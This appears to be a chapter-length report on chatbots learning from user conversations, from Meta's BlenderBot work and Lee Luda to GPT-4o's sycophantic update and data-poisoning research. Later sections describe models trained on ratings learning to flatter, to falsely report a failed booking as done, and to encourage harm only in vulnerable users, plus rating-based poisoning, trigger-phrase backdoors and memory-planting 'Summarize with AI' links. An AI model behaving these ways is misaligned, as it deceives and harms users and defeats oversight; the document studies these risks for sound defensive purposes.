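Tay could have mattered more for simpler kinds of online learning. Neural networks posed no technical barrier to letting a frozen assistant save users' best answers in a shared response store and offer them to other people. Saving answers this way would not make the model forget its earlier training, and entries would be easy to delete. If big companies avoided this because they feared hostile users, Tay may well have influenced them. To show that it did, someone would need to find a proposal for such a feature from between 2016 and 2022, and a manager who rejected it because of Tay.

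## What did later chatbots trained on their users' conversations show?

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) trained several chatbots offline, in rounds, on conversations with their users. The bots improved, but the public's ratings were a poor guide on their own, and the best results depended on paid workers to judge which replies were good. Offline training also did not guarantee good behaviour. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, trained on old private messages, was insulting minorities within weeks of its launch.

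### A bot that asked what it should have said

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built what they called a self-feeding chatbot. After each reply, the bot estimated how satisfied the user was with the conversation. If the user seemed happy, it saved the reply as an example of a good response to the bot's previous message. If the user seemed unhappy, it asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on both kinds of example.

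The researchers tested the bot by having it pick the reply a person had really given from a list of 20. A bot that started with 20,000 examples of people talking to each other was right 30.3% of the time, and adding 60,000 ordinary messages from users and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. The same additions helped a bot that started with 131,000 examples much less, raising its score from 44.7% to 46.3%. Corrections were more useful than ordinary messages, since 20,000 of them helped about as much as 60,000 messages. Training the bot on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers used only replies that users had seemed to like.

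The users in this experiment were paid workers with no reason to corrupt the bot. Its satisfaction check would have done little to stop people who wanted to corrupt it, because the check estimated whether a user liked the conversation, not whether the user's words were worth copying. A troll enjoying a racist conversation would have counted as a satisfied user, and the bot would have saved the troll's lines.

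Hancock and colleagues also found that retraining halfway through collecting the corrections gave a small extra gain of 0.4 percentage points. For future work, they suggested retraining more often or updating the bot online. Researchers at a large company were therefore still proposing online learning for chatbots three years after Tay.

### Players in a fantasy game

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues replaced paid workers with volunteers as the source of training conversations. They built a free text game set in a medieval fantasy world, where each player played a character and talked with a bot playing another. More than 13,000 people took part. The team began with bots trained on paid workers' conversations, then twice retrained them on what players had typed and put the new versions into the game.

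The bots' accuracy at picking the right reply from 20 rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6% on game conversations that the team had kept out of training. They also seemed to become more enjoyable to talk to, since training on game conversations made players about 1.3 percentage points more likely to go on to another scene, with a margin of error of 0.7. The team paid only for advertisements, so each line of dialogue cost a fifth as much as hiring people to write it.

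The game encouraged players to behave by automatically awarding them stars for staying in character and showing their totals on a leaderboard. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring conversations from the training data, accuracy fell slightly, so even those conversations were useful for training. The setting also made rude remarks less of a problem, because they could fit a player's role, as when a thief threatens to steal someone's money.

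The strongest protection was that the bots in the game could only choose their replies from a fixed set of lines, which the researchers had checked for offensive language before release. A hostile player might influence when a bot used one of those lines, but could not make it say a new one. Under the same restriction, Tay could not have repeated the sentences that people dictated to it. However, a bot that can only say what someone has already written suits a game better than an assistant.

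### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Meta removed that restriction with BlenderBot 3, which wrote its own replies. The company opened it to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The largest version had 175 billion weights, could search the internet, and kept notes about the person it was talking to. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as rudeness or being off topic.

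In the technical report *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe their chatbot in the subtitle as an agent that "continually learns", but they explain in a footnote that training would take place in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". They also write that Meta must not deploy a model trained on the new conversations until it has studied the effect on safety. This is a release gate, a set of checks an update must pass before it reaches users.

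The bot offended people almost at once. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported that it had repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. It had also claimed to be a plumber, and called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both "a good businessman" and "too creepy and manipulative". Fortune (2022) had written that the bot "learns from conversations it has", which could easily suggest that users had taught it all this over the weekend.

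Users couldn't have taught BlenderBot 3 these remarks through its weights, which had not changed since the launch. The remarks must have come from the text Meta had trained it on, from web pages it found, or from what the user had said to it. BlenderBot 3 therefore repeated some of Tay's best-known offences without learning live from anyone, which shows that a chatbot can fail in this way with its weights frozen. This does not tell us how Tay came to say such things.

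Meta kept the bot running. In an update to the launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI's research director Joelle Pineau called some of the replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building better systems. She said Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. If that percentage is of the 260,000 messages she mentioned, users flagged about 290 replies.

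An earlier trial gave flag rates of 0.16% for the largest version and 0.04% for one with 3 billion weights. These rates don't establish that the larger model was four times as rude, because they come from about 15 flagged replies among 9,197 messages and 6 among 15,088. Meta also collected the two sets of messages at different times, and different people may have talked to each version.

A low flag rate is not good evidence of good behaviour either. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that paid workers later judged a sample of the conversations and found 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate, about eleven times the share that users had flagged. Only 31% of users had rated anything, and someone trying to get a chatbot to insult people is unlikely to report it when it does. When users did flag a reply as inappropriate,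 the workers considered it good 46% of the time.

Users were much ruder than the bot. The workers judged 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, even though the users had agreed not to provoke the bot deliberately. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if Meta's safety software had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that measure, 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations they studied, about a quarter, were adversarial.

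Publicity seems to have made this worse. In a small trial before the launch, when people found the bot through advertisements, far fewer conversations were hostile. After the press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Zuckerberg. A company that tests a bot on volunteers before publicizing it may therefore badly underestimate how many trolls will later contribute to its training data.

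### Finding the trolls

To learn from such a crowd, Meta needed a way to tell honest users from hostile ones. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on a simple task, teaching a model from users' labels whether a message is safe or unsafe. They took messages that paid workers had labelled correctly and simulated users who relabelled them. Half of these users were helpers, who always gave the right label, and the rest were trolls, who gave the wrong one 80% of the time.

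Their most successful method against these trolls works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, train a model on all the others and have it predict the missing labels.
2. Work out how often each user disagrees with the predictions.
3. If a user disagrees too often, discard everything from that user.
4. For everyone else, discard only the individual labels that the predictions contradict.
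5. Train the final model on what remains.

The method relies on trolls being repeat offenders. One odd label could be an honest mistake, but eight in ten probably aren't.

A gentler version gives each label a trust score instead of banning anyone outright:

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g$$

Here *f* is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, *g* is the average of that probability over the user's other labels, and *α* sets how much weight each one gets. The system can therefore keep a label from one user and discard the same label from another. Suppose *α* is 0.5, the system discards anything that scores below 0.5, and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a user's label. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the system keeps the label, but if they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the system discards it.

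Ju and colleagues measured how often the final model misclassified messages it had not seen. The last column covers what they called "gaslight trolls", who submit only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and label them all as safe.

| Method | No trolls | Half trolls | Half "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
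| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of who is lying | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, discarding both suspicious users and suspicious labels removed most of the damage, cutting the error rate from 31% to 12%. But only 54% of the discarded data was troll data, so honest people's contributions were lost too. Against gaslight trolls, all four filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model had nothing from which to learn that the trolls were wrong.

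A patient attacker could probably get past the filters too. The main tests used trolls who lied most of the time, but someone who labels nine messages in ten correctly, and lies only about one ethnic group, will disagree with the model no more often than a careless helper. The trust score could even help the attacker. Suppose the model gives a false label a 0.2 probability of being right, but the attacker's other labels average 0.9. The score is then 0.55, and the false label stays in the training data. If a user without that record had submitted the same label, the filter would have removed it.

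The filters also work only if most of the labels are right. When half the users lied 80% of the time, 40% of the labels were wrong, so most were still right. But hostile accounts could supply most of the labels on a subject few users discuss, such as the private names that SimSimi's users linked to abuse. The model would then learn from the false labels and might start discarding the helpers instead.

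### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Meta published the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, in 2023. By then the company had collected 353,000 conversations from users who agreed to share them, though Xu and colleagues used only those from before mid-November 2022 in their experiments. They first used the version with 3 billion weights to compare ways of learning from the conversations. They scored the results with a separate model trained to predict whether people would call a reply good.

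| Added to the training data | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| No conversations from the demonstration | 82.9% |
| Everything users typed | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot said | 84.2% |
| The bot's replies that users rated | 85.1% |
| The bot's replies, sorted by a model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| The bot's replies, sorted by a model also trained on paid workers' ratings and safety data | 90.4% |

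Training the bot to imitate the public made it worse, whereas in the fantasy game, players' lines were much better training material than the bot's own. The users partly explain the difference, since the game rewarded people for playing along and the open website attracted trolls. Xu and colleagues add that they graded only the bot's side of the conversation, which may have put training on users' messages at a disadvantage.

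Users' reactions were more useful, but only after the researchers had trained a model to generalise from them, because people had rated too few replies for the ratings to help much directly. The researchers used the model to score all the other replies as well, then trained the bot to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad. The last two rows of the table probably overstate how well this worked, because the scores came from the same model used to train the bot, or a similar one.

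Paid workers' ratings were more reliable than the public's. A scoring model trained on about 94,000 public ratings agreed with the workers 80.7% of the time. Filtering out suspicious users with a method from Ju and colleagues raised this to 82.0%. Training on just 23,000 of the workers' own ratings gave 88.8%, and adding the public's ratings raised that only to 89.2%. The test favoured the workers' ratings because it measured agreement with people like them. Even so, the filter helped little with real feedback, though it had worked well against invented trolls.

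For the full-sized bot, the team repeated the sorting and training three times. New workers then judged its replies in 213 conversations that Meta had already classed as safe. They rated 94.4% of the replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 1.3%. Ordinary users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for BlenderBot 3.

Learning from the sorted replies improved the bot's conversation but made its small version less safe with hostile users. In the most adversarial conversations, that version's share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then trained it to change the subject only when a conversation became dangerous, which raised the share above 99%. The true rate was probably lower, because the software that marked this test had also helped choose the training examples.

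Users mainly showed Meta what people say to a chatbot, including when they want to break it. Paid workers and software made most of the decisions about what the bot should have answered. Jason Weston of Facebook, and later Meta, co-wrote all five papers, so the evidence is narrower than it might seem.

### Lee Luda and other people's messages

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It attracted 750,000 users in 20 days, according to PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021). It told one user that it "really hates" lesbians and used a racial slur for Black people. When someone asked about transgender people, it answered "Yuck, I really hate them", according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021).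 Scatter Lab took the bot offline in January after many complaints. The company apologised in a statement quoted by Input and said it was continuing to upgrade the bot so that it would not repeat such remarks.

No account describes Luda as learning from those 750,000 people. Scatter Lab had trained it on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company had collected the messages through two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. Luda picked its replies from a store of 100 million KakaoTalk messages written by women in their twenties.

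Offline training meant Scatter Lab could have checked all this before the launch, but there was too much for a person to read. At one message a second, reading the whole response store would take more than three years without a break. A reader would also have missed some of the worst replies, because "Yuck, I really hate them" was offensive only as an answer to a particular question, as was BabyQ's "no" about the Communist Party. A list of forbidden words should at least have caught the racial slur.

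Testing the finished bot would have been more practical. People got several of these replies by mentioning a minority group, and a tester could have done the same before launch with a short list of questions. Offline training leaves time for such a test, but it doesn't ensure that a company will run the test or act on the result.

A company also needs the right to use the conversations it trains on. On 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission penalised Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. The two apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission decided that nobody could have understood from this that their messages would help build a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to remove or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. The Asia Business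 Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports the company's position that the response store had been de-identified and consisted of separate sentences that identified no one. According to the headline, Scatter Lab would scrap both the store and the model.

BlenderBot 3's users knew they were talking to a research project and could untick a box to keep a conversation out of it. Luda was trained on texts between friends and partners, some of whom may never have heard of either app. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay the users who had sued it up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, which lists the case as under appeal. The court rejected the company's argument that it did not need consent because training the bot was scientific research. The commission's penalty had come to about 172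 won for each of the 600,000 people. Paying all of them the court's maximum would cost 240 billion won.

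## How do today's assistants learn from users between releases?

Today's big assistants learn from their users much as BlenderBot 3x did, offline and in rounds. The company saves the conversations it may use, removes some personal details, has people or software judge the replies, trains a new version and tests it before release. This process can still go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings. The update passed OpenAI's tests, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

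### Which conversations a company may use

If someone asks an assistant whether a lump on their neck is serious, the company that runs the assistant may train a later model on that conversation. Whether it does depends on the company and usually on a setting the person may never have looked at.

On personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, OpenAI turns on the setting that allows training on chats by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of Claude's consumer accounts to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, ten days later than first planned, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up. Google trains on Gemini chats if a setting called Keep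 Activity is on.

The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage with training on | As long as OpenAI finds reasonably necessary | Up to 5 years | 18 months by default, up to 3 years for chats a person has reviewed |
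| Storage with training off | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | 72 hours |
| What a rating shares, even with training off | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats |
| Chats never used for training | Temporary | Incognito | Temporary |

Rating a reply can override a user's choice to opt out of training. Someone who has opted out might click thumbs-down just to complain about a bad answer to a question about a lump, but OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also train on a rated conversation and stores it for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* When users send feedback, Google collects the accompanying chats, including any files in them.

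Separating a chat from the user's account hides the user's identity from reviewers, but it can also prevent the user from deleting the company's copy. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but not if it has already separated the chat from the account.

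Businesses get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on their ChatGPT conversations unless they agree to share them, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to commercial customers.

Meta gives many of its users less choice. It trains on people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, and Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Europe and Brazil could opt out. According to PolitiFact, chatbot users cannot refuse. They can delete conversations, which Meta says it will not then use in future training. Meta adds new conversations to its datasets on "a rolling, ongoing basis", though this phrase describes data collection rather than how often the company updates a model.

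Meta can also train on messages from people who never used its assistant. *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (Meta, 2025) announced that the company would start training on EU users' chats and offered them a form for objecting. Meta also said that it did not train on private messages between friends. In March 2026 it clarified that this holds unless someone in the chat shares the messages with its AI. If a friend asks Meta AI to summarise a group chat, every member's messages may become training data. Lee Luda's training data raised the same problem on a larger scale.

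A conversation can also affect what Meta shows someone without changing the model. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see (Meta, 2025).

### From a saved chat to a new model

Before training on the question about the lump, the company tries to remove details that identify the person who asked it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company automatically separates chats from the user's ID and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive details. OpenAI says more vaguely that it takes steps to reduce personal information. As with Xiaoice's filter, removing names may not hide the identity of a patient who mentions a rare illness and a small town.

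Next, someone has to decide what a good reply would have been. Google's reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Because reviewers write these suggested replies, a troll can still influence which questions they see but can't easily write the answers, as a troll could with Cleverbot.

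OpenAI then trains the model by imitation, followed by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

A hostile conversation, such as an attempt to make Claude abusive, can also become useful training data. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that if the company's software flags a chat as a possible breach of its rules, the company may use the chat to train the models that detect such breaches, even if the user has turned training off.

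Outsiders can learn how a conversation might end up in training, but they can't trace what happens to a particular one. None of the policies states what share of chats is used in training or how much those chats affect the models. A California law requires AI developers to describe their training data in 12 categories, but PYMNTS reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific dataset in its first filing.

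The new version then has to pass a release gate. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company lists the checks it used for ChatGPT at the time:

- Standard tests measured the model's abilities, such as mathematics and coding, and aspects of its personality.
- Experts talked to it at length to judge whether it behaved well, which the staff called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests looked mainly for serious harm that a malicious user could cause, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide.
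- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, or about one every ten weeks.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI began releasing the fifth of these updates on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version agreed with people too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It praised them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This worried OpenAI, especially because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

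OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Say the main signal scores an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings put the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If *w* is the weight that the developer gives to the ratings, the totals are

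$$\text{honest} = 0.7(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.7 - 0.2w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The honest and flattering replies score equally when the weight *w* is 0.2. At 0.1, training favours the honest reply by 0.68 to 0.63, and at 0.3 it favours the flattering one by 0.69 to 0.64. A developer who raised the weight a little could see no harm until it passed 0.2.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't describe an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation: "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

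The one warning in OpenAI's review before release came from some of the expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. The standard test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to trust them over its experts.

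That A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to judge the result. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on pleasing users, such as whether the model would criticize a bad business plan.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so far more people probably used the flattering model than talked to Tay. It was also available for several days, compared with 16 hours for Tay.

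Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if its metrics were good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some versions before release.

Training in rounds protects against one user's words spreading quickly, which is what most people think happened to Tay. It protects much less against a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Even without trolls, ordinary people clicking on replies they liked would have been enough to produce the flattering update.

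### Why a thumbs-up is hard to interpret

One weight set too high may explain the flattery, but ratings also have faults that no choice of weight can remove. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how chatbots in commercial use were repeatedly retrained. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these predictions mostly agreed with the developers' usual measure of quality, but the developers found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

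One reason was the timing of the ratings. Users tended to rate only the final answer, but a good assistant may have to ask a question first, so a system that learned from those ratings would favour long answers over useful questions. People also often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when both sides were exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the ratings rewarded pleasantries.

Approval rates also varied by activity. If people playing a romantic scene click thumbs-up more often than people asking for a picture, a model can predict approval well just by recognising romance. It could learn to score a dull romantic reply above an excellent picture. Users already happy with the previous reply could also make the next one look better than it was.

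After an experiment with training directly on such signals failed, the developers gave them a smaller role. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, and the developers use predictions of users' approval as extra scores when ranking the candidates for training. This limits the damage because users' approval helps choose between replies but no longer pushes the model towards whatever earns the most approval.

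### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all their scenarios. The model talked to simulated users, and other language models produced the users' ratings. The researchers retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with each new version until the ratings stopped improving.

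Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another scenario, a chatbot therapist learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they gave it good ratings when it supported them.

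The researchers then reduced the share of the therapist chatbot's users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. This would barely affect an average score. If 2% of people are vulnerable and a company picks 100 testers at random, there is a 13% chance that none of the testers will be vulnerable (0.98 to the power of 100). The chance is probably much higher with professional testers, because few of them are gullible.

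The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still dangerous. Removing bad conversations from the training data with another language model worked better, though the trained model sometimes still manipulated people in subtler ways.

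The experiment made manipulation easier to learn than it would usually be in practice. Williams and colleagues generated the vulnerable users with background details implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, so the model had a clear cue. They also admit that one of their other scenarios was unrealistic. In the main experiments users' ratings were the only reward, whereas OpenAI combined ratings with several other signals. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them.

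The result still matters for real assistants because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. A lonely person may not say that they are easily influenced, but a model could learn that certain phrases tend to come before easy praise, even if nobody designed it to look for them.

### Planting a falsehood with ratings

Williams and colleagues mostly studied users who meant no harm to anyone else. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden loyalties in AI systems, warns that attackers with no access to the company's computers could exploit the same rating buttons by prompting the assistant for biased replies and then approving them.

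In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on models with about 7 billion weights. Their attacker could write messages and rate replies but could not edit the replies, so every sentence in the training data came from the model itself. The attacker could still teach the model a false claim by getting it to produce the claim some of the time and approving it whenever it appeared.

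In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, without the attacker's messages. They used both multiple-choice questions, where the model picked between a true and a planted answer, and open questions, where it wrote its own answer.

| What the attacker planted | Planted answer, multiple choice | Planted answer, open question |
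|---|---|---|
| An animal that does not exist | 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model had chosen the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Its scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a company relying on such tests would have missed the attack.

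The difference between the two kinds of question matters because people rarely give an assistant two answers to choose from. When the model described the animal in its own words, it reverted to its earlier training. It produced the planted content only when the researchers raised the attacker's share to 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in just 16% of its answers. Bad code was easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already write it, so training only had to make it more likely to do so.

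The result also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the reported figures were 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. The researchers call the effects of the two methods comparable, but DPO's look much weaker.

Adding honest feedback did not help much. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Honest entries in a shared response store can outnumber hostile ones on the same topic. But most ordinary ratings are about other subjects, such as recipes or cover letters, and do nothing to correct a false claim about the stock market.

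Hillel and colleagues did not test safeguards such as per-account limits or filters for suspicious users, and they note that commercial systems may have some that outsiders cannot see.

### When 250 documents are enough

An attacker who can put whole documents into the training data has more control than one who can only rate replies. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same as the training data grows. Developers had often assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would protect large models because they train on so much text.

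The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to make the model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. This is called a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

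A model's size gave it little protection. A larger model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but that text contained nothing about the secret phrase, so it didn't teach the model that the phrase was harmless.

The 250 documents planted only a simple behaviour, which appeared only after the phrase. An attacker who wanted to harm other people would have to get the phrase into their conversations. The finding doesn't show that 250 documents can make a chatbot believe anything, though it is often taken to mean that. To change what a model says about a well-known politician, an attacker's documents would have to compete with everything else in the training data about that person.

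Souly and colleagues also did not show that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the phrase made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Their smaller tests on that later stage are closer to what happens with users' chats. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a particular phrase followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service for customising models. In both cases, though, they had full control of the training examples, which an ordinary ChatGPT user doesn't have.

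Companies that filter data before training may still miss poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences of this kind, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The attack adapts subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's writing even though the text doesn't seem to mention it, so a reviewer could read every example and find nothing to object to.

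This attack also requires placing examples in the training set, so it is a more obvious danger for data that a company buys or downloads than for thumbs-up ratings. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the trained model as well as the data, by testing how it behaves and looking inside it. A backdoor is hard to find by testing behavior, because a tester who does not know the trigger phrase could ask thousands of questions and get only normal answers.

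## How can users still change what a frozen model says?

Testing a model before release does not settle everything it will say afterwards, because its output depends on the text it reads as well as on its weights. A language model produces each word by calculating

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{context}, \theta)$$

where *θ* stands for the weights. Training changes *θ*. A user who types a message, or publishes a web page that the model later reads, changes the context instead, and the answer can change at once.

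Besides the user's own messages, the context can include the operator's system prompt, web pages written by strangers, and saved notes. A hostile sentence can reach one person or millions, depending on which of these sources it comes from.

### The current conversation

In February 2023 Microsoft gave people on a waiting list access to the chatbot in its new Bing search engine. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a software developer's blog post, reproduces a conversation in which a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing answered that the film, which had come out two months earlier, was not yet released, and insisted that the year was 2022. When the user kept correcting it, Bing stuck to the wrong date, but its replies grew more hostile until it called the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and asked for an apology.

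The user had changed the tone of the replies, but they still contained the same mistake. A language model continues the text it has been given, and by then that text was an argument. Each hostile reply became part of that text and made another more likely.

Microsoft gave a similar explanation after the first week. According to *The new Bing & Edge*, sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected users' tone. Tone doesn't explain the *Avatar* conversation well, because the user stayed fairly polite. Bing's own earlier replies probably did more to make that conversation go wrong.

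Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, and cleared the context when each conversation ended. At most four earlier exchanges could therefore influence a reply. The company said that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns, so the limit would have made little difference to most of them.

This kind of influence normally affects only the person in the conversation, and it ends when they start a new conversation. Bing had no memory between sessions at the time. When a user asked it to recall their previous conversation, it said it stored all its conversations, but then displayed an empty box.

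### Notes that someone else plants

Many assistants now save notes between conversations, and outsiders can tamper with those notes. In 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" links on their websites. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled message, which contains both a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

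Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. They traced the practice to free tools promoted as a way to get a business into "AI memory". All the companies were legitimate, and one sold security products.

The trick works because the instruction arrives as the user's own message. An assistant is supposed to obey when its user asks it to remember something, so a defence that treats only text from web pages as untrusted would miss it. Weeks later, the user might ask which accounting software to buy and get a recommendation that the software's maker wrote.

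Microsoft's researchers counted attempts by finding the links in email traffic, but they do not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. They say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that they could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported earlier. Microsoft also sells the email security service it recommends for finding such links. The count is still good evidence that ordinary companies are trying this, but it does not show that they have changed much of what assistants recommend.

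MITRE's catalogue of attacks has a separate entry for memory poisoning. In Microsoft's demonstration, an invented website appears in the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source after one click. MITRE's entry on Tay doesn't include this kind of evidence.

Each poisoned note affects one user, but a company can offer the same link to everyone who visits its site. If 10,000 people clicked and one assistant in five saved the note, 2,000 people would get biased advice. They could delete the note in the assistant's settings or turn memory off, but most wouldn't know it was there. The company that runs the assistant might find more of these notes by searching all its users' memories for the same sentence, if its privacy rules allowed that.

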